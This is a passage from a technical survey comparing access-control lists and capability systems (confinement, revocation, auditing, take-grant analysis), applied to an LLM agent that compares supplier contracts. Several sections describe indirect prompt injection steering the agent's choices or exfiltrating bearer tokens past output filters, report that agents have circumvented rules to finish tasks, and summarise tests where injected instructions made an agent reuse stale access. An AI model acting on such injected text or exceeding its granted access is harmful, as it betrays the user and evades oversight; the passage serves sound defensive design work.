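Sometimes the attacker is supposed to have some influence. For instance, a customer's bill may depend on the length of the source program the customer chooses. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a region as endorsed, which means the programmer intends it to act on someone else's behalf. Their revised definition tests only the stretches of the program between endorsed regions. An endorsement records that the influence is intended, but does not check that the endorsed code limits that influence properly.

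Rajani and colleagues then prove that the capability semantics prevents all attacks under two restrictions. A reference is sensitive if the attacker wants to change it but may not write to it directly. Neither the starting memory nor the code of trusted, non-endorsed regions may contain a write capability to a sensitive reference. The attacker cannot pass in such a capability either, so the deputy never gets one it could misuse. Rajani and colleagues concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Even the capability version of the Tymshare compiler violates them, because it holds a capability to the statistics file and customers influence the statistics through the programs they compile. It would meet the restrictions only if someone endorsed the code that writes the statistics.

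Their alternative, provenance tracking, starts from access control and labels each value with a lower bound on the principals whose references the program read to compute it. A constant in the program gets the highest label, and a value read from r gets a label no higher than O(r). A non-endorsed region can write to a reference only if the labels of both the value and the reference are at least as high as the reference's owner. In the copying example, the 42 has the attacker's low label, so the deputy cannot write it to r.

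A simpler version tracks only such direct copying and needs somewhat weaker restrictions than capabilities do. It misses the branching example, because 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code and have the highest label. Full provenance tracking adds a label for the current point in the program. Inside a branch, this label drops to reflect the data that decided the branch, then returns to its earlier level. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every attack in the calculus with no restrictions on the code or the starting memory.

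Full tracking costs more at run time and also stops harmless programs, as the last two rows show:

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Direct tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: deputy writes to a reference the attacker supplied | allows | stops | stops | stops |
| Attack: deputy copies the attacker's value | allows | allows | stops | stops |
| Attack: attacker's value decides a branch | allows | allows | allows | stops |
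| Attack: deputy follows a powerful reference already in memory | allows | allows | stops | stops |
| Harmless: copying less trusted data to a more trusted place, with no attacker | allows | allows | stops | stops |
| Harmless: less trusted data decides a branch, with no attacker | allows | allows | allows | stops |

### Choosing among references because of a text

An agent that reads untrusted documents is open to both kinds of designation. In the earlier example of the two supplier contracts, a hidden request for the salary list fails, as the request for (SYSX)BILL would, but hidden text that makes the model misstate a price can succeed. The second case is the copying attack, because the supplier controls the contract and the harness carries the supplier's influence into a summary that the supplier cannot edit.

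Suppose the employee also wants each supplier added to a list of either approved or rejected suppliers, and gives the harness a reference for writing to each list. A hidden line leads the model to choose the approved list. Every capability check succeeds, because the supplier has passed no reference to anyone and the harness is allowed to write to both lists. This is the branching attack, with the model's decision in place of the conditional.

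The capability version of the compiler avoided this problem because its code fixed which capability it used for each purpose. Customers could influence what the compiler wrote, but not whether it used their capability or its own to write debugging output. A language model makes that kind of choice while it runs, based on text that may come partly from an attacker. Requiring the harness to specify which reference it is using gives little protection if the attacker's text can influence that choice.

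Capabilities still limit the damage to the three files and two lists. But to meet the proof's restrictions, the harness couldn't hold any reference worth attacking, which would leave the agent able to do very little. The proofs also cover only writing, so they don't rule out an agent revealing one supplier's confidential terms to the other.

Provenance tracking addresses the right problem but is hard to apply to a language model. In the calculus, the label of the program's current point can rise again once a branch ends, but there is no visible point at which a contract stops affecting what a model writes. A cautious harness would have to treat everything the model produces after reading the contract as influenced by the supplier, so even writing the summary would require an endorsement.

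The harness could instead choose its references before the model reads any untrusted text. The employee's request alone determines that the comparison goes into the summary, so a contract could affect only the summary's contents. This doesn't work for the two supplier lists, because the right list depends on what the contract says. That choice needs endorsement, perhaps from the employee, who could confirm each entry, or from an ordinary program that compares the contract price with a fixed limit.

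## Can a holder be kept from passing authority on?

An agent that reads a supplier's confidential terms might reveal them, and a program that holds a capability might pass it to someone else. Confinement means keeping a program from passing data or authority outside a set boundary. Lampson described the problem in 1973, using the example of a customer who wants to use a service program without letting it leak the customer's data. Many researchers came to believe that capability systems could not solve it, largely because of a short paper Boebert published in 1984.

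### Boebert's attack

Boebert was concerned with rules for classified information. Each subject has a clearance level, each resource has a classification level, and two rules limit access:

- Under the Simple Security Property, a subject may read only resources at or below its own level.
- Under the *-Property (the "star property"), a subject may write only to resources at or above its own level.

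The second rule stops a high-clearance program from copying secrets to a place where low-clearance subjects can read them.

Boebert claimed that an "unmodified capability machine" cannot enforce the *-Property. In such a machine, capabilities are the only control on access to storage. Miller and colleagues retell his example with two subjects and two memory segments. Alice and the segment Low are at the lower level, and Bob and the segment High are at the upper one. A trusted component hands out capabilities according to the two rules. Alice can therefore read and write Low and write to High, while Bob can read Low and read and write High. The attack has three steps:

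1. Alice takes her capability for writing to Low and stores it in Low.
2. Bob reads Low, as the rules permit, and gets the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret in High and writes it to Low, where Alice can read it.

Gong cited this argument in 1989 as proof that a classic capability system cannot solve the confinement problem. Gong thought the main fault was that the right to use access "carries with it the right to grant access". In *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988), Karger also argued that conventional capability systems could not enforce confinement, and proposed a new architecture, SCAP, that could. Both added access checks to capabilities. Miller and colleagues think the problem these checks were meant to fix did not exist. This criticism of capabilities was still common when Fong (2006) wrote about capabilities in programming languages.

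In 2003 Boebert called his paper "no more than an offhand remark" and said it was important because it prompted a later paper by Kain and Landwehr. But Miller and Shapiro found that Kain and Landwehr supported Boebert's claim about object capabilities only by citing and summarizing him.

### Keeping data and capabilities apart

The attack needs Alice to store a capability, and Bob to pick it up, using nothing more than the right to write and read data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems prevent this. Their kernels or language runtimes treat moving a capability as a different operation from moving data, so reading and writing each split into two separate rights. The trusted component can then grant all four rights within a level, but only data rights between levels:

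| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (lower level) | read and write data; read and write capabilities | write data |
| Bob (upper level) | read data | read and write data; read and write capabilities |

Alice can still store her capability in Low. Bob can read the data there, but he can't take the capability out. Capabilities are still the only control on access, so this machine fits Boebert's definition of an unmodified capability machine.

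The reply also relies on the rule that an object capability can be passed only along an existing reference. In a 1997 paper on Java, Wallach and colleagues had objected that two programs that can exchange references can share capabilities without the system's involvement. That is true, but the system can control whether the two programs can exchange references.

Sometimes two untrusted programs need limited contact. Miller and Shapiro connect them with a "data diode", a small piece of code with one variable. The lower program gets a reference that can only store a whole number in the variable, and the upper program gets one that can only read it. A capability is not a whole number, so the lower program can't pass one through the diode. Because this protection comes from the diode's code, somebody who looked only at which objects refer to which would see a path between the two programs and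 could not rule out Boebert's attack.

### Inspecting a program before it runs

KeyKOS, a capability operating system in commercial use from 1983, kept data and capabilities in separate kinds of storage. As Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues explain in *Security in KeyKOS* (1986), a "page" held 4,096 bytes of data and a "node" held sixteen capabilities.

KeyKOS also had "sense keys", which gave read-only access to a whole structure. Any capability a program fetched through a sense key was weakened so that it could not change anything. If Bob has only a sense key to Low, he can still fetch Alice's capability, but the version he gets can't write, so Boebert's attack fails.

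KeyKOS used factories to confine whole programs. Suppose one company owns a secret algorithm and another wants to run it on secret data, and neither trusts the other. The algorithm's owner builds a factory, which is an object that produces running copies of the program. The data's owner then has a factory of their own inspect it for "holes", meaning capabilities through which the program could affect something outside its compartment. A factory with a capability to the algorithm owner's storage allocator would fail the inspection, because the program could use that capability to save copies of the data in space that the algorithm's owner controls. If the inspection finds no holes, the data's owner creates and runs a copy of the program in their own storage.

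According to Hardy's patent *Computer security system*, filed in 1983, capabilities alone were not enough. They can stop unauthorized use of resources, but an application needs its user's data to do its job, and the user may not trust the application's author. The patent describes an inspection of the program's capabilities, including those it could reach indirectly. Because the inspection looks at capabilities, the data's owner never has to see or understand the algorithm.

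EROS was a redesign of KeyKOS, and in it a "constructor" did the factory's job. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, describes the procedure:

1. The developer's tools get an empty constructor from a trusted system service, the metaconstructor.
2. They install the program and the capabilities that every new copy will start with. Then they seal the constructor, and nobody can add more.
3. A user who wants to run the program asks the metaconstructor whether this constructor is genuine, since a fake one could lie.
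4. The user asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world other than those the user provides. The constructor answers yes or no in constant time.
5. If the answer is no, the user supplies storage and processor time, and the constructor starts the program.

Shapiro concedes that an attacker can defeat this by getting the user's software to accept a fake metaconstructor along with a fake constructor.

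In 2000, Shapiro and Weber published a formal verification of the EROS mechanism. Miller and colleagues give the general result that any capability system that controls data transfer and capability transfer independently can enforce both confinement and the *-Property, which directly contradicts Boebert's claim. A proof about a model does not guarantee that the code follows the model, but Shapiro reports in *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* that "fairly serious" model checking of the real code confirmed that it did. Nearly all EROS programs were confined, although only the shell and a few other programs routinely checked for confinement.

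Some leaks remain. A KeyKOS program could time how long it took to read a shared page and perhaps work out whether the page was already in memory, which another program could use to signal to it. Rajunas and colleagues thought a virtual clock would close such channels. Miller and Shapiro limit their claim to open communication and to programs the customer starts. A customer who uses a service already running on someone else's website has no way to tell what connections the service already has.

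### When the capability is a string

Boebert is right about systems in which a capability is a string of bits that works for anyone who knows it. Amoeba, a distributed operating system, used capabilities of this kind, and Gong described capabilities in general this way. Alice can write the string into Low as ordinary data, and Bob can read it the same way. Separate rights for moving capabilities don't help, because the system can't distinguish the string from other data. Preventing this takes extra design work, and Miller and colleagues note that designers of some string-based systems found ways to do it.

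Agents often work with online services that use bearer tokens, which are strings that grant access to anyone who presents them. If a token appears in the text that a model reads, the model can repeat it anywhere it can write, such as in an email, a summary, a search query or a web address that the harness opens for it. An attacker can use an indirect prompt injection to try to make the model do this. Whoever receives the token can use it from another computer, without the agent, for as long as the service accepts it. A filter on the agent's output might catch an exact copy, but it could miss the token if the model wrote it backwards or split it across several messages.

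A reference that stays in the harness does not have this weakness. The model sees only a label such as "contract 1", which the harness looks up in its own table. If a hidden instruction leads the model to email the label to a supplier, the supplier can't use it.

Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that agents can keep secrets at all. Their *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edited for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, includes his proposal for an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests.

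Keeping references out of the text protects the authority to open a contract, but not the contract's contents. An agent that can read the contract and send email can email those contents. If the model runs on another company's servers, the harness sends the text there before the model can process it, and the customer can't inspect the existing connections of that company's service.

### The case against banning re-delegation

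Bucci and colleagues call it an anti-pattern to let someone use a permission but forbid them to pass it on, because such bans make a system both less secure and harder to use. A holder can get around the ban by sharing the password or key behind the permission, which usually gives access to other things as well. The holder can also keep the credential and relay requests for somebody else, which is slower and uses more resources. In both cases, the audit trail no longer shows who was responsible.

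In their example, Alice gives Bob permission to query and update a resource and asks him not to delegate it. Bob wants to run a program that only needs to query the resource. If he could delegate, he would give the program only the query permission. Since he can't, the program has to use his secret, which puts more than the query permission at risk and makes the program's requests look like Bob's own.

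Bucci and colleagues expect agents to evade bans more readily than people do, because agents have circumvented rules to finish their tasks and punishment can't deter them. The draft doesn't measure how often agents or people evade bans, but its argument depends only on a holder having a reason to share and an easy way to do it. They would still let Alice state a preference, which they think most people will respect. They also describe an experimental system, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned employees when a delegation broke company policy and let them give a reason for going ahead.

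The designers of KeyKOS had reached a similar view. Others had proposed capabilities that programs could not copy, or could use only under certain conditions, but Rajunas and colleagues found these restrictions inconvenient and doubted that they worked. Instead, KeyKOS let programs copy capabilities freely and controlled which programs could communicate across a boundary.

### What a system can enforce against relaying

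Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish two ways for a user to get information they had no right to read. In a *de jure* transfer, the user acquires the right. In a *de facto* transfer, somebody helps them get the information, usually as a copy, and they may never acquire the right. A ban on re-delegation covers only *de jure* transfers. If Alice can read a file and send messages to Bob, she can still send him the text.

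A system can stop a holder from sharing or relaying authority by leaving no path from the holder to an outsider, though covert signals such as timing may still get through. A factory checks that no such path exists. Bucci and colleagues say that only the most restrictive environments can prevent sharing and relaying.

When the holder does need to communicate, the system can still limit the access it can use on others' behalf. A holder with read-only access to two contracts can't change them or open a third for someone else. Relaying also ends when the holder stops running or loses its access, whereas a copied token can keep working without the holder.

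Suppose the agent comparing the two supplier contracts starts a helper agent to read contract-a. If the harness allows delegation, the helper gets a reference to that contract and nothing else. If the harness forbids delegation, the first agent can still read the contract and paste the text into the helper's instructions. The helper then learns the same terms, but the file log records only the first agent's access. To keep those terms from the other supplier, the harness would have to deny both agents every tool that sends text outside the company, including one that opens web addresses. The employee would also have to check the summary before forwarding it.

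## How is authority taken back?

### Deleting an entry from a list

To withdraw Bob's access to contract-a under an ACL, the owner deletes Bob's entry, and the system refuses the next time Bob asks to open the file. The owner doesn't need to know how Bob got access or what he has done with it since. This simplicity is a real advantage of ACLs, but deleting the entry can still leave Bob with access:

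- Unix checks permissions only at `open()`, so if Bob's program opened the file this morning, it can go on reading.
- A busy service may remember for several minutes that Bob is allowed in, instead of consulting the list for every request.
- Bob may also be in the audit team, which has its own entry. Removing him from the team may not help immediately, because a Linux process keeps the group memberships it started with.
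- The list identifies accounts. If Bob has copied Alice's password or one of her access tokens, the system treats his requests as hers.

An administrator can also end Bob's sessions, clear the cached answers, check his group memberships and change Alice's password, but each is an extra task, often done in a different place.

### The claim that capabilities cannot be revoked

Once Alice gives Bob a capability, nobody but Bob can remove it in the basic object capability model, because there is no list entry to delete. Chander and colleagues concluded that with unforgeable references "revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues call this the Irrevocability Myth. They agree that Alice can't take back Bob's capability, but point out that she could have given him a capability to an intermediary that she can switch off.

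The method comes from Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), which also examined more direct methods and found problems with each. Alice could search Bob's memory and weaken every copy of the capability, but Bob's program might move copies around during the search, and other programs might already have some. The system could forbid copying, but then Bob couldn't pass the capability to another program he calls. The owner could change the resource's internal identifier, but this would disable everyone's capabilities for it.

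The intermediary is a forwarder, which Redell called a caretaker. Suppose Alice has references to Bob and Carol, where Carol can be any object, such as a file.

1. Alice creates two small objects, a forwarder and a switch. They share one variable, which contains a reference to Carol.
2. Alice sends Bob a reference to the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. Bob sends messages to the forwarder as if it were Carol. It relays each message to Carol and returns her reply.
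4. When Alice wants to end Bob's access, she uses the switch, which clears the variable.
5. Bob still has his reference to the forwarder, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

Miller and Shapiro write the forwarder in about a dozen lines of code, and they don't need to know in advance which messages Carol accepts. According to Miller and colleagues, the claim that capabilities can't be revoked is true of capabilities that work like door keys, because that model has no way to put an intermediary between the key and the door.

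Alice has to plan ahead, because once she gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, she can't put a forwarder between them. Forwarding also adds a step to each message. Redell worried that calling a separate program for every memory access would take far more work than the access itself, so he also described links that the operating system follows on its own. A link can carry reduced rights, so Alice can withdraw Bob's permission to write but let him keep reading. KeyKOS and EROS reduced the overhead further by recording where a chain of forwarders led.

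### Everyone Bob passed it to

If Bob wants to give Ted access to Carol, he can only give Ted the forwarder, because that is all he has. When Alice uses her switch, Ted loses access too, as does anyone he passed the forwarder to. Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists. To cut people off separately, she creates a forwarder for each of them. Bob can do the same by putting a second forwarder in front of the first and giving Ted the second one. Bob can then cut off Ted alone, and Alice can still cut off both.

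Revoking everything a person has delegated is not always desirable. In the mailing-list thread *Question about a capability pattern*, Thierry (2022) discussed what should happen when an employee, Bob, leaves a company. If the company revokes everything Bob delegated, every "worker bee" program in his old service has to get its access again. If regaining access is easy for these programs, it may be just as easy for a sock puppet, a false identity that Bob set up to keep his access. Thierry suggested a service that recognizes the genuine programs and moves their capabilities out of Bob's control before the company revokes his access. Such a service would need a record of which programs are genuine, so it would bring back some of the identity checking that ACLs do.

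### References that get past the forwarder

A single forwarder is not enough if Carol gives out references. Suppose Carol is a folder, and Bob requests contract-a through his forwarder. Carol returns a reference to the file, and the forwarder passes it on. Bob can now use contract-a directly, even after Alice uses her switch.

The remedy is a membrane, a set of forwarders that grows as references pass through it. In the version in Miller's thesis, it works like this:

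1. Alice puts a forwarder around Carol and gives it to Bob.
2. When a message or reply passes through, the membrane lets plain data such as numbers and text through unchanged.
3. It replaces every other reference with a new forwarder to the same object, which follows the same rules.
4. All the forwarders check one shared variable, so a single switch disables them all.

Bob therefore receives a forwarder to contract-a instead of the file itself. The membrane also has to wrap references going in. Otherwise, Bob could give the folder an object of his own to notify when a file changes, and the folder could later send that object a direct reference to the file. Because the membrane wraps Bob's object on the way in, it also wraps whatever the folder sends to that object.

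Membranes are harder to build than they sound. Programs often test whether two references lead to the same object, so a membrane has to remember its wrappers and remove them when an object returns to its own side. The two sides must also share no global variables through which they could exchange references. The programming blog tvcutsem explains both requirements and describes how Firefox uses membranes to separate code from different websites. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives machine-checked specifications, for a formal language, of what forwarders and membranes guarantee when the surrounding code is untrusted.

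### Keeping a record of copies

A system can avoid forwarders if it records where every capability came from. Redell described such records as a family tree. Each copy becomes a child of the capability it came from, and revoking a capability affects all its descendants. This caused difficulty because programs sometimes copy a capability just to move it. If Alice copies hers to a new place and discards the original, she is left with a child, which she can't use to revoke the original's other children.

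The operating system kernel seL4 keeps a record of this kind, the capability derivation tree, and has separate operations for copying and moving. Its revoke operation deletes every capability that derives from a chosen one, in whichever program's table it is, and leaves the chosen one in place. The kernel can find them all because it keeps the capabilities itself. (CHERI processors let programs keep capabilities in ordinary memory, which makes finding them harder.)

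For most kinds of object, the tree is shallower than Redell's. The original capability can have copies below it, but a copy of a copy goes on the same level as the first copy. If Alice gives Bob a copy of the original and Bob gives Ted a copy of his, Alice can revoke both, but Bob can't revoke Ted's. Endpoints, the objects through which programs send each other messages, have an extra level. A server can make a separately marked capability for each client, keep it, and give the client a copy. The server can then revoke one client's access without affecting the others.

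Revocation in seL4 also makes it safe to reuse memory. Before a program can put new objects in a region, no capabilities to the old ones may remain, so the program revokes every capability derived from the one for that region. The kernel destroys each object when its last capability disappears. Revocation can stop partway if the kernel destroys the thread that started it, or if the kernel deletes the storage containing the capability whose descendants are being revoked, since the authority to continue is lost with it. According to the kernel's manual, developers should design their systems so that neither can happen.

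### Comparing the methods

A fourth method is expiry. Whoever grants access sets an end time, and the system refuses requests after that time. Many web tokens work this way.

| | Deleting an ACL entry | Forwarder | Derivation record | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revoke | anyone who may edit the list | whoever has the switch | whoever has the capability that the others derive from | nobody needs to act, because the grantor chose the end time |
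| How selectively | one account or group on one resource | one grant and everything passed on from it | all copies below the chosen capability | each grant separately |
| How fast | at the next check, which may not come until the file is reopened | at the next message | as soon as the kernel has deleted the copies | only at the end time |
| Running cost | checking the list | an extra step per message, and more for a membrane | storing the record, and deleting each copy on revocation | renewing access for long tasks |
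| During a network failure | fails if the editor can't reach the list | fails if the switch can't reach the forwarder | fails if the holder can't reach the kernel | works if the resource's clock is right |

Redell wanted revocation to take effect immediately and to be available to anyone who passes on a capability, not just the owner. Forwarders come closest to meeting both goals. Revocation through seL4's derivation record is fast, but it usually doesn't let intermediate holders like Bob revoke the copies they pass on.

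With forwarders, the effect of a network failure depends on where the forwarder runs. If it runs on Alice's computer and her connection fails, Bob loses access even if she wanted him to keep it. If it runs next to Carol, Bob keeps access and Alice can't stop him. Alice could add expiry to the second arrangement, so that the forwarder switches itself off unless she renews it every minute. Bob would then have at most a minute of unwanted access after her connection failed, but the failure would also interrupt his legitimate work.

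None of these methods can take back data that Bob has already read or undo changes he has already made. Miller's membrane lets data through unwrapped because data gives "only irrevocable knowledge".

### Coding agents that keep access too long

Every method except expiry depends on somebody noticing that access is no longer needed. AI agents that write software often get broad access for a whole task, even if they need some of it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for removing such access when the step ends.

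PORTICO sits between the model and its tools. For each task, somebody writes a rule file that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for, which events end each grant, and what it may never do. In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second:

1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file and its tests.
2. It asks for the second file. The rule file allows this, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it. Each handle works for one resource, one kind of operation and one grant.
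3. The agent edits the second file through its handles.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it removes the handles from the agent's list of tools.
5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Only events that the surrounding software observes, such as a test result or a person's approval, can end or extend a grant. The model cannot do either by writing that it has finished a step.

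Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open-weight model. One set of 17 scenarios put tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. Another set had 37 coding tasks, many of which required temporary extra access. The model attempted each one five times under each setup.

| | Full access | Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | Sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO with grants |
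|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of forbidden actions, 17 scenarios | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding tasks completed | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same rule file defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden. The second row is more informative, since it shows that an agent confined to its starting access failed most of the coding tasks and that temporary grants recovered most of the loss.

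To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and stayed within its scope. When the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended, PORTICO refused all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times. In six further cases, the model used a grant properly once and then received a malicious instruction to use it again to change files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. The version without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

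A system that never withdraws handles is bound to accept old ones, so these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access. Santos-Grueiro says the six cases are not estimates of how often such attacks succeed. In a small check with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, none took a forbidden action in any of three tasks, with or without revocation.

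PORTICO also hides expired handles from the model, but the benefit is unclear. When Santos-Grueiro left a broader set of options visible and kept the same checks, blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 on one group of tasks and fell from 48 to 39 on another. No forbidden action got through in either group.

Revocation lowered the success rate in supplementary runs on real Python projects. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some grants ended too early, some rule files offered no way to renew access, and some models didn't ask for access again. Nobody measured how long the rule files took to write.

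A grant may end after a tool call has received permission but before it runs. PORTICO avoided this in the tests by handling one request at a time. A system that runs several at once would have to check the handle again just before each action takes effect. The same problem can occur with ACLs and forwarders.

### Cancelling the contract comparison

Suppose the employee who asked an agent to compare two supplier contracts cancels the task halfway through. By then the agent has read contract-a, opened contract-b, written part of the summary, and started a helper agent to check some figures in contract-b.

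If the harness runs under the employee's own account, deleting the ACL entries that give it access would lock the employee out too. If it runs under a separate account made for this task, a launcher program can delete that account's three entries. The agent then can't open the files again, but it can keep reading contract-b through the descriptor it already has, so the launcher also has to stop the harness and the helper.

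If the launcher uses forwarders, it gives the harness three and keeps their switches. When the employee cancels, the launcher switches off the contracts' forwarders, and the next attempt to read either contract fails. The helper loses access too if its reference came through the same forwarder. The launcher could leave the summary's forwarder on for a few more seconds so that the agent can mark the draft as unfinished.

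On a system like seL4, a server program would provide the files. The server could keep a separate capability for each file in this task and give copies to the harness. Revoking the server's three capabilities would remove the copies from both agents without affecting the employee's own access.

If the only safeguard is a ten-minute limit and the employee cancels after four minutes, both agents can keep working for another six minutes. A one-minute limit would shorten that delay, but the harness would have to keep renewing its access during a long comparison.

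PORTICO might have withdrawn access to contract-a once the agent had finished reading it, before the employee cancelled. But comparing two contracts often requires rereading the first, so ending access after one reading could make the agent fail the task.

Whichever method the company uses, the model has already read contract-a and could still pass on its terms, so cancelling should also stop the model and the helper. The employee still has to decide what to do with the half-written summary.

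## How can an auditor find out who holds what?

People can only withdraw access that they know about. Suppose an auditor is checking the company whose agent compares two supplier contracts, and asks three questions:

- Who can read contract-a now?
- What can the agent reach now?
- Who could gain access to contract-a later?

If the company uses ACLs, contract-a's list shows who can read it. Finding out what the agent can reach takes much longer, because the auditor has to look for the agent's account in the list of every file on the server. If the company uses capabilities, the auditor can read the three entries in the harness's C-list in seconds to find out what the agent can reach. But to find out who can read contract-a, the auditor has to search every program's C-list, because any of them could hold a reference to it.

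Even the quick lookups can lead to further work:

| | ACLs | Capability lists |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read contract-a now? | read one list, then look up the members of any groups in it | search every subject's list, including for forwarders that lead to the file |
| What can the agent reach now? | search every resource's list for the agent's account and its groups | read one list, then follow any references to folders or other programs |
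| Who could gain access later? | find out who may change the lists and groups | find out who can pass references to whom |

A system could avoid the full searches by keeping an index in both directions, though it would have to update the index at every change. An index doesn't help an auditor find copies of bearer tokens, because an online service can list the tokens it has issued but not who else has a copy.

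### The 1975 case for lists

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists review of access as a weakness of capabilities. To find out who could reach a segment of memory, someone would have to search every segment in the system for copies of the capability, then trace every path by which other users could reach those copies. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that an ACL only "apparently" answers the question directly, because the answer also depends on who may change the list.

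They described several ways to make the search smaller. A bit in each capability could forbid storing copies of it. The system could allow capabilities only in certain segments, as the CAP and Plessey 250 computers roughly did, so an auditor would need to search only those. A counter could limit the length of the chain through which a program gets a capability. All of these make capabilities less flexible.

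Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to combine the two designs. Capabilities would provide fast checking at the lowest layer of the system, and an ACL above them would record who was allowed to do what. Unix similarly checks a file's permissions once and then returns a descriptor.

### Groups, administrators and shared accounts

An ACL is easy to review when each entry is one person, but an entry can also be a group, and groups can contain other groups. Contract-a's list might have only two entries, Alice and "procurement", while procurement includes "regional buyers", which includes a group of outside contractors. The auditor then has to search through the group memberships, though a program can do this quickly if it can read all the groups. If the list uses roles, the auditor similarly has to find out who has each role and what it permits.

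Shared accounts are harder to audit. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the unit of accountability, so an access control list can't distinguish between two people who use the same account, or between Alice and an agent that runs under her account.

The list also leaves out people who could add themselves. In one arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a department's administrator can edit any list in the department. They object that nothing checks this power. By contrast, a manager who wants to open an employee's locked cabinet may have to get the key from a security office, which logs the request.

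Saltzer and Schroeder compared how hard it is to produce an accurate list. They did not measure whether organizations read such lists carefully or remove entries that nobody needs, and a manager can approve even a short list without looking at it. Bucci and colleagues similarly expect that when agents ask for permissions one at a time, users will get tired of the interruptions, click OK without much thought, and eventually grant broad access to make the questions stop. This is plausible, but their draft gives no figures for how often it happens.

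### Why no algorithm can always predict access

Who could gain access later is the safety question, which no algorithm can answer for every HRU system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for systems that consist of an access matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a short sequence of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend read access:

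1. Check that the owner's cell for the file contains "own".
2. Add "read" to the friend's cell for the file.

A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not have it. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. All ordinary sharing is therefore a leak, so the test is useful only if it ignores leaks by subjects the auditor trusts. Harrison and colleagues did this by deleting those subjects from the matrix. Li and Tripunitara point out in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (2005) that this is a mistake, because other subjects might still pass a right through a trusted one. They instead keep trusted subjects in the matrix but don't let them start any changes.

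For the proof, Harrison and colleagues built a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, out of access rights:

- Each square of the tape is a subject, and it owns the subject that represents the next square.
- The symbol in a square is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another such right, which only the subject at the machine's current position has.
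- Each rule of the machine is a command that changes the symbol and moves the state to a neighboring subject. If the machine runs off the end of the used tape, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every access control system.

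An auditor may still be able to answer the question for one particular system. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which every command has only one step. That excludes even a command that creates a file and records its owner, which takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard the one-step case is. If a system can't create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always answer the question, but it may take impractically long.

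Safety can still be decidable when owners control access to their own files. Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that the result makes safety undecidable in all such systems, and their algorithm decides it for the Graham–Denning scheme in time at most proportional to the cube of the input's size. So undecidability is not a point against ACLs in particular. But a safety analysis may not tell an auditor much, because an untrusted owner can give access to anyone.

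### A small graph worked by hand

The take-grant model restricts how rights can move, and this makes future access easy to determine. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, describes a system as a graph in which labeled arrows show who has which rights over what. Only subjects can act, and they have four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can acquire any right that it has.
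- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose the agent, its helper and a program that emails suppliers (the mailer) are subjects, and contract-a and a shared folder are objects. They start with these rights:

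```
agent   --read-->   contract-a
agent   --take-->   helper
helper  --grant-->  folder
mailer  --take-->   folder
```

The mailer seems unable to get the right to read contract-a. Only the agent has that right, and although the agent can take rights from the helper, it has no grant right with which to give the helper anything. But if all three programs cooperate, they can get around this:

1. The helper creates a new object, a box, with take and grant rights over it.
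2. The agent takes the grant right over the box from the helper.
3. The agent grants the box the right to read contract-a.
4. The helper takes that right from the box.
5. The helper grants it to the folder.
6. The mailer takes it from the folder.

The auditor doesn't have to find this sequence, because two subjects connected by a take or grant arrow can always share rights, whichever way the arrow points. Bishop calls a group of subjects connected this way an island. The agent and the helper form one island, and the mailer is another.

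Rights can pass between islands over a bridge, which is a path of take and grant arrows. A bridge has either only take arrows, all pointing the same way, or exactly one grant arrow, with any take arrows pointing toward it. The path from the helper through the folder to the mailer is the second kind. A subject can therefore acquire a right if a chain of islands and bridges connects it to a subject that already has the right. If an object holds the right, some subject must also be able to take it out, and if an object receives the right, some subject must be able to put it in.

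Suppose the mailer has a grant right over the folder instead of a take right. The path then has two grant arrows, so it isn't a bridge. Both programs can put rights into the folder, but neither can take them out, so the mailer can never get the right to read contract-a, however many new objects the programs create.

Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph. New objects don't complicate the check because they can pass rights only between subjects that were already connected.

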